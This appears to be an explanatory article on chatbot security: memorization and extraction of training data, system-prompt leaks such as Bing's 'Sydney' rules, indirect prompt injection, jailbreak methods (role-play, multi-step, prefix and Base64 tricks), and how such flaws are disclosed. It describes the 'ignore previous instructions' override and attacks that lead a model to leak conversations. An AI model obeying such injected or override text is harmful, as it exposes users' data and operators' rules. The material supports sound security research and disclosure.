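# Data leaks and jailbreaks in deployed chatbots: what researchers found and how they disclosed it

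## What chatbots can leak and how security flaws are disclosed

A deployed chatbot is a language model that a company offers to the public, together with the filters and rules around it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. Since 2023, academic researchers have shown that they can make such chatbots reproduce text from their training data, reveal users' conversations and break their operators' rules. After each finding, the researchers had to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. They and the AI companies borrowed from practices that the computer security field had developed over some thirty-five years for disclosing flaws in ordinary software, though these practices don't fully suit chatbots.

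Until late 2022, large language models were used mostly by researchers and programmers, and a model that reproduced some of its training text was mainly a matter for research papers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began sending a company their medical worries, work documents and accounts of family quarrels, and anyone with a browser could try to break the company's rules. The companies also kept their training data secret, so outsiders could find out what a model had stored only by extracting it from the model.

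### The parts of a chatbot

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Its developer first collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is small. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to lower this penalty.

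A language model lowers its training loss mostly by learning grammar, style and facts that recur across many pages, but memorizing a specific string, such as a phone number, lowers it too. Suppose the number has ten digits and each digit is one token. A model that has learned only that a digit comes next can do no better than give each one a probability of 1/10, for a total loss of about 23 in natural logarithms. A model that has memorized the number can give each digit a probability of 0.99, which reduces the total to about 0.1. The training objective therefore rewards storing some text word for word, although nobody asked for that. The number is stored only as a strong tendency of the weights to produce those digits after certain other tokens, so an engineer cannot open a file and delete it.

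A pretrained model continues any text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Alignment training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers until it replies helpfully and refuses some requests, such as those for help with weapons. This changes which outputs are most likely but does not remove any training text stored in the model's weights.

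The company builds a product around the model. The operator (the company itself, or a business that rents the model) writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and is normally hidden from the user. Filters, often smaller models, check what the user sends and what the model produces. Servers store conversations so users can return to them. Many chatbots also have tools to search the web, open files, read a user's email or run code.

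The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and the text of any web page a tool has fetched as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train the model to respect them, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces the difference between an instruction and text to work on.

### Four kinds of failure

A chatbot can leak text from its training data. Suppose a piano teacher posted her address and mobile number on a neighborhood forum in 2014 and deleted the post a year later. By then a web crawl had copied it. A developer trained a model on the crawl, and now a stranger gets a chatbot to print the number. This harms the teacher, who may never have used a chatbot and has no account from which to complain. If the leaked text were a novel, the harm would fall on its author. Memorization means that a model's weights store specific training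 text in a way that lets someone recover it. Extraction means getting the model to output that text, verbatim or nearly so.

A chatbot can also leak its operator's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. For example, an airline's system prompt might tell its support chatbot to offer refunds only to passengers who ask twice, and a passenger might get the chatbot to recite that instruction. This leak harms the airline and arguably benefits the passenger. The harm to the operator is usually embarrassment or a copied idea, but it can be worse if the system prompt contains a password.

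Leaking a user's own conversation is more serious. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to help him write to his doctor about his drinking, and then ask it to summarize a web page. If the page contains hidden text telling the chatbot to send the conversation to someone else's server, and the chatbot does so, the man is harmed even though he did nothing unusual. Conversations can also leak when the model works correctly. A programming error may show one customer another customer's chats, or an eavesdropper may guess the topic from a side channel, meaning something observable about the system, such as the size or timing of its encrypted messages.

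The last kind of failure is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its alignment training or filters should block. For example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, and the user rewords the request until it answers. No private data has leaked, and the likely victim is someone outside the conversation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call a jailbreak universal if it works consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. The distinction helps a company decide what to fix first, because a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests is a bigger problem than one that works on a single request.

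Prompt injection, which is easily confused with jailbreaking, is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that the operator or user expected to contain only material for the model to work on, and the model follows them. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no such separate channel. When the instructions are in a web page, email or file that the chatbot reads, as in the example of the man and his doctor, the attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the user may be its victim.

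Jailbreaks and prompt injections are methods that can each lead to more than one of the four failures. For example, an attacker may use a jailbreak to extract training text, or a prompt injection to extract the system prompt.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and disclosure

Security researchers distinguish a vulnerability from an exploit. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as any state or behavior of a system that lets someone break an "explicit or implicit" security policy, and an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. An exploit against a chatbot is often only a passage of text. Many passages may use the same vulnerability, so a vendor that blocks one of them may leave the vulnerability in place.

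When a model prints the piano teacher's number, it is producing output that its training made likely, and it may not break any written rule. Whether that counts as a security flaw depends on whether the company had an implicit obligation to her to keep the number private. Reasonable people can disagree about this, and a researcher who reports memorized text as a vulnerability is taking the view that the company did.

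Under full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw publishes the details as early as possible and without restriction. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and stays silent until there is a fix or an agreed period ends. This silence is called the embargo. Some finders tell no one, usually because they want to use the flaw or sell it. Vendors long called coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC and others dropped that name because vendors called it irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, while finders said the same of vendors' slow patching.

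CERT/CC was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that spread across the early internet in November 1988. According to Communications of the ACM, the Computer Emergency Response Team was founded on November 14 of that year. In its public announcement a month later, DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, said the team would serve as a focal point for "identification and repair of security vulnerabilities" among researchers on the network, reasoning that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house. CERT/CC says it has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities ever since.

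CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the usual roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, usually the same person, writes it up and sends it to the vendor. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other work and prepares a remedy, and the reporter confirms that the remedy works. Then one or more of them publish an advisory. Deployers, the people who run the affected product, install the fix. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in when a vendor does not answer, when the two sides disagree, or when one flaw affects many vendors.

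Disclosure can stall at the vendor, so coordinators and researchers set deadlines. On October 9, 2000, CERT/CC put into effect a policy of publishing each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this rule, but allows earlier publication when attackers are already using a flaw and later publication when the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC may also decline to publish a report.

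The better-known deadline is 90 days, set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies. For over a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, last revised July 2025). Under the current rule, the vendor has 90 days from the report to get a fix to users. If it meets that deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that people have time to install it. Without a fix, the team publishes on day 90, unless the vendor commits to releasing one within 14 more days. The deadline is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If the vendor says it will not fix the flaw, the team stops treating the report as confidential and publishes the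 details.

Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" for the older arrangement in which the vendor picks the disclosure date. The term now usually has a broader meaning, which includes Project Zero's practice of giving vendors a deadline.

Vendors mostly meet the deadline, by the team's own count. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The team published the remaining 60 unpatched. Google has occasionally allowed more time, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in the design of processors.

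In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of earlier public notice (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of each report, it publishes the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical detail. The practice was still in use on November 3, 2026, when Google Project Zero's list included six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

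In a bug bounty program, a vendor pays outsiders who report flaws within a published scope, which states the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Many vendors add a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements in bounty programs have been weakening an earlier norm, in which the finder kept quiet for a few months and then published.

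### One bug from report to publication

A flaw in the driver for the video-decoding chip in Google's Pixel 10 phone shows the routine working. The driver, a small program through which other software controls the chip, lets a program treat the chip's control registers as part of its own memory. But it did not check how large a region the program had asked for. A program that asked for too much could also rewrite memory beyond the registers, including the core of the operating system. The team found the flaw after two hours with the code and wrote a full exploit in less than a day, according to Google Project Zero (2026).

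| Date | Days since report | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | 0 | Project Zero reports the bug to Android's reward program |
| By about December 1 | 7 | Under the trial rule, the public list shows the product and deadline |
| February 3–5, 2026 | 71–73 | Google ships the patch in its monthly update |
| February 22 | 90 | The deadline that would have applied without a patch |
| March 5–7 | 101–103 | Under the 30-day rule, technical details become public |
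| May 2026 | over 150 | Project Zero publishes a full account with the faulty code |

The fix took 71 days according to the post, or 73 according to an entry in the Google Project Zero list for 2025 that matches the bug by product and report date. That was quick, since none of the Android driver bugs the researcher had previously reported was patched within 90 days. Google had rated the flaw High. It initially rated a Pixel 9 bug with the same security impact only Moderate, and that bug took more than six months to patch. The vendor's severity rating, which outsiders do not control, can determine how long users stay exposed.

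The routine can also go badly. In June 2025, Google Project Zero reported a flaw in an audio decoder that Dolby supplies to phone makers. An attacker could exploit it by sending a message, even if the victim never opened it. Dolby had a first fix out for ChromeOS in September, but the Pixel team told Project Zero that it had not received the fix until October 8. Project Zero published the details on October 15. Samsung patched its phones on November 12 and Google patched the Pixel on January 5, 2026, so the flaw was public for 82 days before Pixel owners had a fix (Google Project Zero, 2026). Project Zero thinks a likely cause of the slow response was Dolby's advisory, which played down the danger, and Android had rated the flaw only Moderate.

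A fix for a chatbot involves fewer parties, because the company that makes the chatbot usually also runs it and customers don't have to install anything. Hosted services are a closer precedent. CERT/CC observes that operators can repair flaws in cloud services in place and that often no public disclosure follows. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, did disclose one such flaw. In February 2017 a Project Zero researcher noticed that Cloudflare's servers were returning stray pieces of memory inside ordinary web pages. eWeek's *Cloudflare Patches Data Leakage Flaw Reported by Google* (2017) dates the report to February 18 and the announcement to February 23, a gap of five days, compared with months for the phone bug. But the leaked memory held login tokens and other private data, and Cloudflare (2017) acknowledged that search engines had already cached some of it, so repairing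 the servers could not by itself remove those copies.

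## Extracting memorized text from research models, 2018 to 2022

Before chatbots, many researchers believed that a language model trained on a very large body of text would not memorize particular passages, because such models hardly overfit. A model overfits when its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is much lower on its training text than on new text of the same kind. A large difference suggests that the model has learned the examples themselves and not only the patterns they share. Developers trained large models on so much text, and repeated it so few times, that the average loss was nearly the same on training text and new text.

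A model trained on ten million documents could memorize a thousand of them perfectly without visibly changing its average loss. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues studied membership inference, a weaker attack than extracting text because it reveals only whether a given record was in the training data. They found that overfitting was enough to make this attack possible, but that it could also work without overfitting.

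### Planted secrets and the exposure measure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) hid secrets in training data and tried to recover them from the trained models. In their first experiment, they added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a small model, with about 600,000 weights, on this text to predict one character at a time. They stopped when its loss on held-out text was lowest, before further training could cause overfitting. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

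"The Secret Sharer" demonstrates memorization and also defines a measure of it, called exposure. A tester plants a random secret with a fixed format in the training data, trains the model, and then lists every possible secret in that format from most to least likely under the model. The planted secret's position in this list is its rank.

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

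Suppose the secret is a random nine-digit number. There are 10⁹ possibilities, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, the second term is log₂(1), which is zero, so the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. Finding the number would take about 500 million guesses on average without the model, but only one with it. A rank of 1,000 gives an exposure of 19.9 bits. A rank in the middle of the list gives 1 bit, which is typical of a number that was not in the training data.

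When Carlini and colleagues ran this test, the planted number ranked first. The runner-up, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less likely according to the model. Even so, an ordinary user might never have seen the planted number. It began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so anyone who accepted the most likely digit at each step would have got the first digit wrong. The researchers wrote a search program that always extended the most probable partial number first. It found the secret in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

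The researchers also tested whether overtraining caused the memorization. They trained a model on only 5 percent of the news text so that it would overfit quickly. Its loss on new text fell for the first ten passes through the data, then began to rise. Exposure peaked at the same point and did not increase as overfitting got worse, so the model had memorized the secret while its predictions on new text were still improving. Two standard remedies for overfitting, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, made no significant difference to exposure.

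Differential privacy did work. The developer limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to each training step. Estimated exposure fell from 31.0 bits to 2.8 in the most accurate model trained this way. (The researchers estimated exposure from a fitted curve, which can slightly overshoot the true maximum.) Loss on new text rose from 1.17 to 1.26, and training took 10 to 100 times as long, which is a serious drawback for a model that already takes months to train.

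Planted secrets are artificial, so the researchers also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which a US regulator had released during its investigation of the company. They looked for ten credit card and social security numbers that the employees had sent, and extracted three. They also tested a commercial product, Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in email and was trained on the messages of millions of users. A phrase planted once among a billion training sequences left no measurable trace, and even one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, too little to extract.

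A year later, Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offered a theoretical explanation for some memorization. Feldman argued that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and that a model which sees a rare case only once may have to memorize it to get similar cases right later. His argument concerned classifiers, which assign labels to examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far theory of this kind applies to more typical datasets. The theory also does not explain why a model would store a random number that helps it predict nothing else.

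### Extracting training text from GPT-2

The researchers in the planted-secret tests knew the format of what they were looking for, and most of their models were small. The tests therefore left open whether a large model trained on web pages would reveal any of that text to someone who did not know what it contained. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The paper quoted the prevailing view that a model's copying from any given work was "at most, *de minimis*", a legal phrase for too little to matter. GPT-2 seemed to fit that view, because its loss on training text was only about 10 percent lower than on new text.

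The choice of target also limited the harm. OpenAI had published the model and trained it on public web pages, so any text the researchers extracted was already public. But OpenAI had never released the dataset, so the researchers could not design their attack around its contents.

They began by generating 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. For a third of these, they gave the model no text to continue. For another third, they made its first token choices more random so that it would begin with unusual text, then reduced the randomness so that it could complete a memorized passage. For the rest, they prompted it with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages.

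Next they ranked the samples by signs of memorization. The basic measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If it gives each one 0.99, the perplexity is about 1.01. Memorized text should have low perplexity, but text that is merely easy to predict, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated many times, has low perplexity too.

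The researchers therefore compared perplexity with the length of the text after compression by zlib, a compression program. A repeated phrase compresses to almost nothing, so its low perplexity is expected. But if GPT-2 gives a low perplexity to a random string of letters and digits, which hardly compresses, that is probably because the string was in the training data. Other rankings compared GPT-2's perplexity on a sample with that of its smaller versions, which memorize less, or with its own perplexity on the same text in lower case.

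The researchers combined three ways of generating text from GPT-2 with six ways of ranking it, which gave them 18 lists. They took 100 samples from near the top of each list, for a total of 1,800. Four of the researchers searched the web for exact matches, and GPT-2's creators then checked the samples against the training set. They confirmed that 604, about one in three, were memorized. The rate varied widely with the methods of generation and ranking. Of the 100 samples generated without a prompt and ranked by perplexity alone, 9 were memorized, compared with 67 of the 100 prompted with web text and ranked using zlib compression.

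Most of the 604 memorized passages were news items, log files, software licenses and the like. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. GPT-2 produced one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The researchers got that person's permission before printing the example with the details masked. They also reported their findings to OpenAI, where some of them worked, but said they could not hope to warn everyone training large models.

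All of the leaked text came from the public web, but Carlini and colleagues argued that using information outside the context in which people shared it can violate their privacy, even if it was never secret. The person in their example had posted the contact details for a software project. GPT-2 also reproduced some material that publishers had since removed from the web. The piano teacher whose deleted forum post remains in a training set is in the same position.

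The study's best-known claim is that GPT-2 memorized strings found in just one document. A document here is a whole web page, which can repeat a string many times. In the nine examples the researchers listed, the string appeared between 10 and 311 times on its page. They also examined a page that repeated many Reddit links. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared 33 times or more, but none of the three listed links that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none without extra hints. This is good evidence that GPT-2 can memorize a string from a single web page, but not that it can do so from a single mention.

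### Discoverable memorization and how it grows

Checking candidates by hand was slow, and it could not show how much GPT-2 had memorized in total. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied models with public training data. The GPT-Neo models came in four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion weights, and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection that anyone could download. The researchers could give a model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and see whether it produced the rest.

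Researchers now use the term "discoverable memorization" for what this test finds. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by splitting a passage of training text into an opening p and a continuation x. The model discoverably memorizes x if it outputs exactly x when given p. If the piano teacher's post read "for lessons, call" and then her number, the tester would type those words and check whether the model produced the number. In the GPT-Neo experiments, the continuation was always 50 tokens, about 25 words, and the model always output the most likely next token.

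Testing the whole Pile would have kept one graphics processor busy for more than 30 years, so Carlini and colleagues used samples. To study trends, they built a sample with far more long and repeated passages than the Pile really has. Three things increased the share of passages that a model completed:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share by 19 percentage points, or nearly 6 points for each doubling.
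- **Duplication.** Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and completed many more of those that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Length of the opening.** The 6-billion-weight model completed 33 percent of passages when given 50 tokens and 65 percent when given 450.

These percentages show how memorization changes, but they greatly overstate how much of the Pile the models memorized, because the sample contained extra duplicates. To estimate the overall share, the researchers drew a second sample at random. Any competent model can complete some passages by guessing, such as a list of numbers, so they used GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, as a control. In the sample with extra duplicates, GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. From the random sample, the researchers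 estimated that the largest GPT-Neo model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile beyond what GPT-2 could guess.

Larger models memorized more than smaller ones within each family, but size was a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Meta's OPT models were trained on text that overlapped with the Pile, but their developers had removed duplicates from it. An OPT model with 66 billion weights completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo, even though it had about 500 times as many weights. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the OPT data had been carefully prepared or simply because it was different data.

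Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, gave further evidence that language models can memorize text without overfitting. They tracked models of up to 13 billion parameters through training, using a looser test that counted a token as memorized if the model's top prediction was correct. Larger models generally memorized more of their training text before overfitting began. One model, which they studied more closely, memorized nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives. This is a privacy concern because personal data consists largely of names and numbers.

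### Removing duplicates

Repeated text was the easiest to extract, so removing the repeats was an obvious defense for developers. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found many repeats in standard datasets, even those whose creators had already tried to remove them. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

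Lee and colleagues removed duplicates in two ways. One program found every string of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once and deleted the extra copies. Another found groups of nearly identical pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the names of cities, and kept one page from each group. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, and had each model generate 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9 percent of the original model's output tokens belonged to long passages copied from the training set. For the models trained on the cleaned versions, the figures were 0.19 and 0.14 percent. Removing duplicates did not reduce general accuracy, and training on the smaller datasets took less compute.

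In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) explained why the effect was so large. They found that a model outputs a passage about 1,000 times as often when it occurs ten times as often in the training data. Reducing ten copies to one should therefore cut the rate at which the passage appears by far more than a factor of ten. They also tested two of the C4 models, and the one trained on deduplicated data produced about a twentieth as many distinct copied passages of 400 characters as the other.

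When Carlini, Lee and their colleagues tested the C4 models with true openings, removing exact duplicates cut memorization from 3.6 to 1.2 percent for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times. It did not help with passages that had occurred more than about 100 times. They suspected that cleaning programs miss some copies, since a passage with small changes may not count as a duplicate. Lee and colleagues also warned that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords or medical records, which developers should never train on.

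Developers adopted deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an open model with 20 billion weights, reports that only two of the larger models then publicly known, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, had clearly been trained without it. The developers of some other models had not described their data well enough to tell. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) treats deduplication as a regular step in preparing data.

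### The gap between known and recovered text

By the end of 2022, researchers had two very different estimates of how much training text could be extracted from a language model. Given the first 50 or so tokens of passages from their training data, many models could complete roughly 1 percent of that data, according to a later summary by Nasr and colleagues. Attackers who lacked the training data had recovered far less. For the attack on GPT-2, Nasr and colleagues put the recovered share of the training set at about 0.00001 percent, while Carlini, Lee and their colleagues put it at 0.00000015 percent. Both figures seem too low. The 604 recovered samples were at most about 1,000 characters each, so together they come to at most about 0.6 megabytes of the 40-gigabyte training set, or 0.0015 percent. Even that is several hundred times smaller than 1 percent.

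Part of the gap came from comparing different models and datasets, and part from the labor of checking, since the GPT-2 team had examined only 1,800 of its 600,000 samples. The rest had two possible explanations. Models might output most of their memorized text only when prompted by someone who already has the words that come before it, in which case outsiders could do little harm. Or attackers might already be extracting large amounts of training text without recognizing it, because they had nothing to compare it with. Nobody had yet measured extractable memorization, the training text that an outsider can get without access to the training set, on a large enough scale to tell which explanation was right.

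## The first attacks on public chatbots, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT without publishing its weights or training data, so outsiders could test it only by typing messages and reading the replies. Users soon found that they could get past many refusals by asking ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, and they shared their prompts on Reddit and on a website that ranked them by votes. In the spring and summer of 2023, academic researchers began to measure how often such tricks worked and to investigate why.

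### Bing Chat's hidden rules

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, built with OpenAI technology, and opened it to a limited number of testers. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got it to print its system prompt by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and copy out the text that came before the conversation, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The data scientist Riley Goodside had demonstrated this method, called prompt injection, on OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2022. A blogger had also used it to expose the system prompts of Notion AI, a writing assistant, according to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*.

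The system prompt gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and told it not to reveal that name. It also told the chatbot to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people and not to reproduce copyrighted books or song lyrics. One rule covered requests like Liu's. If a user asked for the rules, the chatbot was to refuse because they were "confidential and permanent". Willison (2023), the British programmer who had coined the term "prompt injection", quoted this rule on his blog on February 9.

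A chatbot can invent a plausible list of rules, so Liu's result alone did not prove that the text was real. On Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Two different requests are unlikely to produce the same invented text. On February 14, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine and "part of an evolving list of controls". In a statement quoted by BGR, she explained that Sydney was the internal code name of a chat feature that Microsoft had explored earlier.

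By Friday, February 10, Liu's original request no longer worked. He told Ars Technica that he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a filter. He then got the rules again by another method, which showed that the vulnerability was still there. The leak did little harm because the rules were mostly about the chatbot's tone and the kinds of content it should avoid.

### Why a model cannot reliably keep its instructions secret

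A model's input includes the system prompt each time the model computes the next token, and the model can copy any part of its input into its output. This ability is necessary for ordinary work, such as quoting from a report that a user has pasted. An engineer can store a password on a server where visitors to a website can't reach it, but a rule that the model must apply has to be in the model's input.

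A rule against disclosure is just more text in that input. It makes disclosure less likely, and alignment training can reduce the likelihood further. But the probability also depends on what the user writes next, and the user can keep trying. If each new wording has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

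An operator can add a filter that blocks replies containing lines from the system prompt, but a user can get around it by asking for a translation or a summary. Even a filter that caught every version of the text could not hide a rule that affects the chatbot's behavior. If the airline's chatbot refuses a refund the first time and grants it the second, a passenger who asks twice can work out the instruction without seeing it. Operators should therefore assume that users will learn what is in the system prompt, and keep passwords and customer records out of it.

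Liu typed his instructions into the chat himself, but the same weakness makes indirect prompt injection possible.

### Searching for personal data in ChatGPT

Liu extracted text that Microsoft had placed in the model's input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, looked for personal data that ChatGPT might have memorized in training. They could not check OpenAI's training set, so they chose data that was probably in it. They used the Enron emails, copies of which are on several popular websites, and the web pages of computer science professors, which often list office phone numbers and email addresses.

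The researchers gave ChatGPT a person's name and asked in three ways for that person's email address or phone number. The first was a direct question. The second put the question after a role-play jailbreak circulating on Reddit. For the third, which they called a multi-step jailbreak, they invented an earlier exchange in which ChatGPT had already agreed to the role play, and they invited ChatGPT to guess if it did not know the answer. OpenAI's programming interface let them write both sides of that earlier exchange. They also tried asking five times and taking the most common answer.

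| Data sought | Direct | Jailbreak | Multi-step | Multi-step, most common of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 enron.com email addresses | 0 correct | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| 100 other email addresses from the Enron emails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 professors' email addresses | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 300 phone numbers from the Enron emails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 professors' phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call the enron.com addresses "frequent" and the other addresses from the emails "infrequent". These labels refer to the part after the @ sign, not to whether a person's name is common. The best method succeeded on 59 percent of the frequent addresses, and no method succeeded on any of the infrequent ones.

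This difference probably has more to do with guessing than with memory. Most Enron addresses had the form firstname.lastname@enron.com, so a model that knows the pattern can work out an address from a name without having memorized it. The researchers acknowledge that success with such addresses does not necessarily mean that ChatGPT had memorized them. Phone numbers are a better test because nobody can work one out from a name, and ChatGPT produced none of the 350 correctly. A few of its answers shared six or more consecutive digits with the true number, but the shared digits were usually the area code and the next three digits.

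The best evidence of memorization came from a separate test. The researchers supplied details of 50 emails, such as the sender, recipient, date and subject, and asked for the text. Most attempts failed, but ChatGPT reproduced one long email word for word, which is hard to explain unless the email was in its training data.

The experiment shows that ChatGPT's refusals were easy to bypass. Asked directly, it gave no email address for any of the 88 Enron employees in the main count, though with five attempts each it gave a correct one for 7 of them. With the multi-step jailbreak, it gave an address for 85 of the 88. It also gave addresses for 97 of the 100 people in the infrequent group, but all of them were wrong. The jailbreak got ChatGPT to answer, but could not extract correct personal data that the model had not stored and could not guess.

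Bing Chat was a bigger privacy risk, and the researchers didn't need a jailbreak to get personal data from it. When asked directly, it gave the correct email address for 47 of 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. The researchers suspected that most of this data came from the professors' own web pages, which the search engine found and the model read. One professor had written "[at]" instead of @ to keep spammers' programs from collecting the address, and Bing Chat converted it back when asked. The researchers could also name an institution and ask for a list of people and their email addresses.

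All of this was already public, but a spammer could now collect it with very little work. The two chatbots also pose different risks to someone like the piano teacher. Bing Chat could find her number only while it was still online, but a model that had memorized it could reproduce it years after she deleted her post.

The paper mentions no advance report to OpenAI or Microsoft. The researchers masked the personal details in their examples and kept their list of professors private, but they released their code. They credited OpenAI with making direct requests ineffective. They recommended that developers remove personal data before training and check both requests and answers with separate filters.

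### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

By mid-2023 there were many jailbreaks but no good explanation of why they worked. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes, both resulting from how developers train chatbots.

The first is competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for predicting text well, for following instructions and for refusing certain requests, and a user can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Suppose a library trains a chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. A reader asks for the ending, and also asks the chatbot to begin its reply by happily promising to tell it. The second request is harmless in itself, and training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the promise, the most likely continuation is the ending, because in the text it learned from, people who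 have just promised to tell a story rarely refuse in the next sentence.

Wei and colleagues argue that this conflict is built into the training. They point to the published method for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, that method adjusts the model to maximize

rating of the answer − β × (change from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

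where β and γ are numbers that the developer chooses. The rating rewards refusals where they are appropriate. The other two terms keep the model close to what it was before, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. Even during alignment training, then, the model may gain by giving up some safety for better text prediction. More data or a larger model would not remove this trade-off.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a vast, varied body of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, so it can handle some requests that are unlike anything it learned to refuse. The library's reader might write the question in Base64, a code that represents any data as a string of ordinary characters. A large model can learn Base64 from text on the web. If its refusal training contained only questions in plain language, it may decode the question and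 give away the ending.

The researchers built attacks from these ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. They tried 30 methods, including a control that made the request plainly, and labeled the answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer, even an inaccurate one.

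The researchers used two further controls to test whether an attack worked for the proposed reason. In the first, GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests when told to begin with an eager acceptance, 2 when told to begin with a plain greeting, and 1 with no attack. These results fit the theory, though the numbers are small. The second control gave stronger evidence. GPT-4 answered 8 requests when the researchers forbade the words and phrases that refusals usually contain, and none when they reversed those rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers.

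The simple attacks based on the two causes worked on at most about half of the requests, while the best combination worked on 30 of 32 with GPT-4 and 26 of 32 with Claude. For every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model. The researchers then tried their top three attacks on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked on 96 percent of these with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

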